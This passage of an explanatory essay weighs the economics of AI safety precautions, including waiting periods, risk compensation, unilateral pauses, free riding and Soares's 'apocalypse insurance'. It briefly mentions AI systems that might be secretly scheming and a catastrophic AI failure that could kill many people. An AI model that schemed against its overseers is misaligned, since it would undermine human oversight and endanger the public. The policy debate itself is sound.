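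| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.2–0.3 |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 0.75–1.5 |
| A ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 7.5 |

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, each figure in the last column is a tenth as large. Lost income would add to these figures. If AI would permanently raise growth from 2% to 10%, starting a year later would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year. Over 40 years, they would lose about three years of consumption, or a further 1.6 points at Jones's value of life. This exceeds the loss from the deaths, but it assumes that losing 7% matters as much to people many times richer than we are as it does to us. Jones's more risk-averse planners would give the lost income much less weight.

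If we count only deaths, a delay is worthwhile when safety work reduces the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points a year. That means removing 15% of a 5% risk each year, 7.5% of a 10% risk, or 75% of a 1% risk. At 5%, a delay of a year or two would easily meet this test if it greatly reduced the risk, as Amodei believes it could. Halving the risk in two years, for example, would remove 2.5 points, when only 1.5 are needed. A ten-year slowdown would have to remove 7.5 points, which is more than the whole risk. People who want many years of delay generally think the risk is much higher than 5% or also count future generations, and either belief would be enough to justify the delay.

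Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of extinction, so these thresholds are more useful for showing what someone must believe than for choosing a number of days. They may also be too strict for pacing, because a waiting period delays only the benefits that need a more capable model. A hospital could use the new model from the first day, while the company that made it couldn't yet use it to build the next one.

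A company could let a waiting period pass without making anything safer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes reserving the waiting period for safety tests. A developer would register a fingerprint of each new version of a model with an outside auditor, and could use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some dangers, such as large groups of agents acting together, take longer to find.

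Lifland treats the small effect of the six-week delay on the arrival of dangerous AI as a weakness. That is right if the goal is to postpone dangerous AI, but the small effect is an advantage for someone who wants safety work done with little harm to the sick. If Anthropic's staff did spend six weeks improving security and alignment, and powerful AI will arrive only two or three days later as a result, the benefit equals the harm at a risk reduction of about 1 in 20,000. It would be hard to find a better trade-off, but only if the remaining safety problems are of a kind that people can solve in weeks.

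## How drivers, developers and rival countries respond to precautions

A precaution that seems worthwhile can do less good than expected, because people change their behavior once it is in place. A driver who feels protected may drive faster. An AI company with better safety tools may build something more dangerous, and a less careful rival may overtake a country that slows down. The decision rule gives the right answer only if *p*₁, the probability of disaster with the precaution, accounts for these reactions.

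### Whether seatbelts make people drive worse

Economists call it risk compensation when people behave less carefully because they feel better protected. Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975). From the late 1960s the US government had required new cars to have seatbelts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman used figures for 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate depended on factors including income, speed, drinking and the proportion of young drivers. He then projected what the rate would have been in later years without the new rules.

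The actual death rate was no lower than Peltzman had projected. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars than he projected, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more nonfatal crashes. Drivers taking more risks in response to safer cars would produce this pattern, and Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall.

His evidence was fairly thin. The projection relied on 19 yearly figures, and the shift from occupants' deaths to pedestrians' deaths did not show up when he compared states with one another. Most drivers at the time also didn't wear their seatbelts, so the belts are very unlikely to have made them reckless.

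A driver would have to drive much more dangerously to cancel out the protection of a seatbelt. If a belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, she would need to have 82% more crashes of the same severity to face the same risk of death as without it (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82). If wearing it led her to have 10% more crashes, she would still be about 40% less likely to die. But the pedestrians around her, whom the belt doesn't protect, would be 10% more likely to be hit.

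Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had better data for "The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (2003). They compared belt use and road deaths across all US states from 1983 to 1997, a period in which almost every state introduced a seatbelt law, at different times. People may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Cohen and Einav looked at the changes in belt use that the laws produced.

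More belt use led to fewer deaths among people in cars. If belts had also made drivers careless, we would expect more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. They also found that belts saved far fewer lives than NHTSA's estimates implied, likely in part because the most reckless drivers are the last to obey a seatbelt law.

The evidence supports wearing seatbelts and requiring people to wear them. Some drivers may take slightly more risk when belted, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

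That finding may not carry over to AI. A driver gains a few minutes by speeding, whereas a company that trusts its safety tools enough to release a more powerful model might gain billions of dollars. Much of the added danger would fall on other people, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's figures. Insurers call a version of this problem moral hazard, in which customers take more risks because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that insured AI companies might do the same, but thinks insurers can limit it by inspecting their customers and requiring safety standards. There seem to be no data on AI developers comparable to Cohen and Einav's.

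### The doomed climber

Safety work might make an AI catastrophe worse even if nobody becomes careless. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be irresponsible to give it to her.

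Their argument about AI has the same structure.

1. AI will at some point fail badly. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

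If safety measures lead people to build more dangerous systems, it follows that we shouldn't provide them. Cappelen and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions, because sterilising surgical instruments doesn't lead anyone to make more dangerous instruments. Seatbelts are presumably exempt for the same reason.

Most people who work on AI safety would reject the first premise, since they hope to prevent the failure altogether. But a postponed failure can be so much deadlier that a good chance of preventing it isn't enough. Suppose a failure today would kill a million people, and safety work would either prevent it for good or postpone it until AI was powerful enough to kill ten million. The work reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing the failure. If the later failure would kill everyone, the chance has to be nearly 99.99%.

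Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good, because the people who write the rules and operate the off switches make mistakes. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while powerful systems can do enormous damage without it. Even if AI improved our defences as fast as it increased the danger, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more harm the later it came.

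They are not much more hopeful about measures that limit the damage, partly because such measures may make it harder to predict when the failure will happen. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years that AI has been developing. A failure certain to happen in year five does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to happen in year one or year nine, the average date is the same, but the average damage is 41 units. But they accept that some measures could pass their test. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab one as she fell.

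The argument is weak because it focuses on the first failure. Refusing the chalk protects the climber because a few broken bones would end the climb. But AI developers might respond to 10,000 deaths by fixing the fault and carrying on. Withholding safety measures would then have added an early disaster without preventing the later one.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but we should obviously still save it. They argue that an early AI disaster differs from the attack on the village because it might frighten people into preventing later disasters. That is possible, but elsewhere in the paper they reject the hope of learning from failures, partly because institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons.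 If institutions are that slow, an early disaster is also less likely to lead them to prevent later ones.

Their argument also counts against some precautions much more than others. Alignment research during a race between companies is like the climber's chalk if it mostly lets them build and sell stronger systems. A pause stops systems from getting stronger, which is like keeping the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues mention restrictions on hardware, or a ban on certain kinds of AI research, as policies that might follow if the argument is sound.

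### Hoping for a useful accident

Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote another paper, with Simon Goldstein, about ways humanity might survive powerful AI. One is that a serious accident leads people to ban it, which the three consider more likely than a ban prompted by careful thought. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied to that paper, but her reply also bears on the one about the climber, because it casts doubt on what an early accident would achieve.

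Some dangers give no small warnings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules before the whole system had become fragile. If AI gradually weakened many connected institutions in this way, the first noticeable failure might be severe whether or not anyone had taken precautions. Vredenburgh suggests developing something like the stress tests that central banks now use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

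She also objects on moral grounds. A regulator who goes easy on AI companies in the hope that an accident will create support for a ban would be using the people killed in it as a means to save others. A regulator who relaxed the rules only to help the economy wouldn't be doing that, but he would need a lot of luck, since the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to threaten humanity.

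Yet Vredenburgh agrees that politicians are unlikely to reason their way to a ban. Many European laws appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that we shouldn't choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. The principle leaves open how much activity counts as one policy. Suppose a government forbids anything with a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each of the next 100 AI models adds 0.05%. No single model comes near the limit, but together they create a risk of almost 5%. Similarly, a driver who considers one trip at a time can talk herself out of wearing a seatbelt. A seatbelt law avoids the problem by covering all her trips.

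### Precautions that concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize using probabilities of extinction to make policy, think some drastic precautions would do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will probably change society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. The main dangers would then come from people using AI to exploit, deceive or attack one another. To guard against these dangers, they want many people to have access to good AI and many institutions to be able to cope when something goes wrong.

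They mainly criticize nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on releasing model weights. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Outside researchers also lose the access they need to find such flaws. A country that depends on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared for a leak of the weights.

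Matthew Petti makes the case more heatedly in the libertarian magazine Reason. He argues that regulators with a near-religious belief in superintelligence want to leave AI to an "unaccountable monopoly", and that enforcing a ban on uncontrolled research would require tyranny.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting open models if AI is a normal technology, but they acknowledge that this would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it is not. They prioritise policies that would help in either case, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They would promote open models more cautiously and be ready to change course.

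The usual reply is that over-regulating AI would be a much smaller mistake than under-regulating it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She also thinks that if AI was as valuable as its supporters say, people who stopped it would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry that they would to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

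Suppose a restriction would do 100 times as much good if AI is uncontrollable as it would do harm if AI is normal. It is then worth having if the chance of uncontrollable AI is at least about 1%. That is a strong argument for accepting lost growth or some unnecessary bureaucracy. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nonproliferation could make a catastrophe more likely, because that claim puts the restriction's benefits in doubt. Their objection applies most clearly to rules that let a few favoured companies continue. A limit on everybody would not give those companies a monopoly, although some authority would still need the power to enforce it.

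"AI as Normal Technology" argues that both the benefits and the dangers of AI will come mainly from its use across society, which takes time because organisations such as hospitals and factories have to reorganise around it. This argument for slow change doesn't cover an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones, because the company doesn't have to wait for other organisations to reorganise.

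### Slowing down alone

A driver who buckles up gets nearly all the benefit. An AI company pays the whole cost of its safety research, but Trout notes that competitors capture much of the benefit. If one company caused an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the backlash would hurt the whole industry, so each company would like the others to be careful. Economists call it free riding when people enjoy protection that others paid for.

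Suppose each of two countries could slow its AI development at a cost to itself of $2 trillion, and each slowdown gave both countries extra safety worth $1.5 trillion apiece. If both slow down, each gets $3 trillion in safety for $2 trillion. If only one does, it loses $0.5 trillion overall and the other gains $1.5 trillion at no cost. Each country does better by not slowing down, whatever the other does, so neither slows down and each misses a net gain of $1 trillion.

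Free riding doesn't always prevent a country from acting. The United States pays for most of the world's asteroid defence, as Chevalier found, and might reasonably fund safety research for its own citizens' sake even if nobody else contributed. Rivals can also undo a slowdown, so a leading company acting alone can create only about as much delay as the length of its lead. If it is two months ahead and stops for a year, a rival will reach the same point only about two months later than the leader would have.

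The money at stake makes a voluntary slowdown even harder. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders thought the AI race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, which they would need profits to justify. President Trump had ruled out a slowdown, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models.

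The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks that would backfire. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can lower the risk by monitoring training closely or waiting when something looks dangerous, but that they can afford to do so only if they are ahead. If the careful companies paused now, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he would save the lead for later. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent.)

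He adds that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI isn't secretly scheming, so a pause until alignment is solved would never end. But by that reasoning, communication would never be solved either. Decker himself points out that we can't prove we understand one another's words, and says we have to be content with communication being "solved enough". People could end a pause once alignment met the same standard.

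Decker was supporting Scott Alexander, the blogger who coined "safe uncertainty fallacy". In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". On this view, a company worried about AI should stop building it whether or not its rivals do, and its employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a global pause, his Plan A, but expects it to fail. In that case, under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment should stay ahead and use their lead at the end to make their AI safe before anyone catches up.

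Whether a careful company should quit the AI race depends largely on how much safer its AI would be than a careless rival's. Suppose the careful company is leading, and its AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it quits, the rival will build an AI with a 20% risk, unless the shock of its quitting leads to a global agreement that cuts the risk to 5%. Quitting reduces the risk only if the chance of such an agreement is above two in three. But if nobody really knows how to align a superintelligence, the careful company's AI might carry an 18% risk, and quitting would reduce the risk if the chance of an agreement were above about 13%.

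These figures are made up, but they show why people who agree that AI is very dangerous can give a company opposite advice. Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also accepts that we should prepare for Plan A to fail, but he expects reasonable campaigns for stopping to do more good than harm even if it does.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that a company would end if others didn't join it. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products. In Irving's example, if the company resumed with a shorter lead and the risk rose from 10% to 11% as a result, a one-in-six chance of an agreement would make the pause worth trying. Irving also thinks a company can pause more easily on its own terms than under an agreement, because it can define the pause to suit how its teams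 already work.

Plan C depends on the company having a large enough lead over its rivals to complete the final safety work. In the pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects that Anthropic may end up less than a month ahead. With a lead that short, the plan would fail if the final safety work took a year. Racing also pushes rivals to go faster, so a company trying to gain a little time for itself can leave the world with less time overall.

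Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). However thoughtful its supporters are, he says, Plan C amounts to the same argument as cruder calls for national dominance, that "we are the good guys" and so should build the dangerous technology first. He reminds Alexander that Alexander's older essays recommended methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Anyone can race, and the leaders of every AI company and country may sincerely believe they are the careful ones.

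*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he has always said his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. So he and his critics mostly agree about what everyone should do together, but disagree about what one company should do when the others won't pause.

Some safety measures raise this problem less than others. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes Alexander's argument, made elsewhere, that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. A country with that advantage could easily pay an extra 2% and stay ahead, but it couldn't be sure of staying ahead if it stopped for several years.

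### Making everyone buckle up

Seatbelt laws worked best where the police enforced them strictly. Cohen and Einav found that belt use rose about twice as much in states where officers could stop a driver just for being unbelted as in states where they needed another reason. A driver loses nothing by buckling up when others don't, but an AI company that takes precautions alone may lose its customers. A similar law for AI would also greatly reduce that loss, because the company's rivals would have to take the same precautions.

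A fire code is a closer analogy still, because a fire in one house can spread to the next. nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's remark that the code is expensive and many people dislike it, but it provides "a form of collective safety". Nielsen adds that we fight fire by controlling building materials, watching for fires and maintaining institutions to deal with them, rather than by trying to make matches safe. This is much like the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

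Compulsory insurance has a similar purpose. Nearly every American state makes drivers carry liability insurance, which pays the people they injure, whereas house insurance protects the buyer. Trout suggests that AI companies should insure one another through a jointly owned company, and that the government should make cover compulsory if that fails. The joint insurer would gain from safety research that no single company wants to pay for, just as the insurer of a whole neighbourhood gains when fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours. American nuclear plants already use shared insurance pools, and Trout partly credits their insurers for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents.

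Requiring insurance doesn't guarantee that people will be careful. Cohen and another economist, Rajeev Dehejia, found in a 2004 study of US states that when more drivers had car insurance, more people died on the roads. This seems to be stronger evidence of risk compensation than any found for seatbelts, perhaps because insurance, unlike a seatbelt, pays for the damage a driver causes. Compulsory AI insurance would therefore need conditions or prices that reward care.

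There is no world government to pass a seatbelt law for countries, so countries would have to agree on limits and check that others kept to them. A forum commenter, charbel raphael, accepts that there are strong objections to a naive pause, but says "they argue for a verified, mutual slowdown, not against slowing down". The commenter mentions a 210-page study that found a pause enforced through AI hardware feasible, and a call by 22 countries, initiated by Finland among others, to keep AI under human control. The call is far short of a treaty, but the two countries in the earlier example would each gain $1 trillion from an agreement that both could trust, so they have a reason to pay for inspections.

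### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has suggested that AI developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance". He starts from a principle he thinks even a committed libertarian can accept. If a factory fills its neighbours' air with lead dust, the owner should pay for the damage, and should have insurance if the damage could be more than the owner can afford. Soares considers it a form of theft to let people take huge risks, keep the profits and leave others with the losses.

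Ordinary liability insurance wouldn't work here, because an insurer that could never face a claim would charge almost nothing. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay in advance, directly to everyone whose life it puts at risk. Several readers pointed out that this isn't really insurance. It is closer to a pollution tax whose revenue goes to the people who breathe the air.

One commenter tried to work out the bill, using the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, or about $2 quadrillion, and spread the cost over 77 years:

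0.0038 × $2,000 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $0.1 trillion.

That is about $100 billion a year, or $12.50 for each person alive. It is about 7% of the $1.4 trillion a year that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on scaling up AI, so the industry could probably pay it and carry on.

The commenter noted that this leaves out the value of human life. Counting eight billion lives at $10 million each raises the bill to $3.9 trillion a year, nearly three times the industry's expected spending. Also using the AI researchers' 5% raises it to $52 trillion a year, about half of everything the world produces. Valuing each life at $1 million instead would still give $5 trillion. So the charge could amount to anything from a moderate tax to an outright ban, depending on two disputed numbers.

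Spreading the payments evenly until 2100 also undercharges anyone who takes the risk soon. If a company built a superintelligence in three years and it killed everyone, people would have received about $300 billion of the $7.6 trillion they were owed under the commenter's method. A better scheme would charge developers before each dangerous step. It would also have to charge less for safer methods, or it would give developers no added reason to be careful.

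The commenter worried that the method was almost Pascalian. Under it, anyone with a 1-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. That charge is consistent with the $100 billion figure, but it would be a heavy burden on a small laboratory if officials could assign it such a probability without good evidence.

Someone would have to set the probability and collect the money. Soares mentions prediction markets, but traders, like the buyers of catastrophe bonds, would have no reason to price in extinction. One reader objected that a libertarian would hardly want to let lawmakers punish people for harm they had not yet caused and might never cause. Others asked who, if not a state, would deal with a developer that refused to pay. Soares imagines that people might refuse to trade with it, but he doubts that the world could organise such a boycott. A scheme that covered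 only some countries would leave developers elsewhere free to take the same risks without paying.

Soares presents the payment as a fair trade, in which people consent to a small risk for enough money. One commenter would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if they already had $50 million. If everyone had to agree, a single rich person could stop AI development everywhere by refusing. If a court or government set the price instead, people would be paid for a risk they never accepted, which is closer to the compulsory purchase of a house than to a trade.

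Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, which might give them a way around the charge. A company that planned to keep 10% of the wealth created by superintelligence could offer to keep 9% and call the difference its premium. If the wealth was large enough, one percentage point might be worth far more than $100 billion. But nobody would receive anything until the danger had passed, and the company would go on taking the same risk. Forbidding such deals, however, might block a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making life wonderful permanently.

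Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had not meant it as a practical policy. He wants governments to shut down the development of dangerous AI because he doesn't think the world can run a system of payments. For someone with his view of the risk, such a system would have much the same effect as a shutdown, since no company could afford the premium on a disaster that is almost certain to happen.
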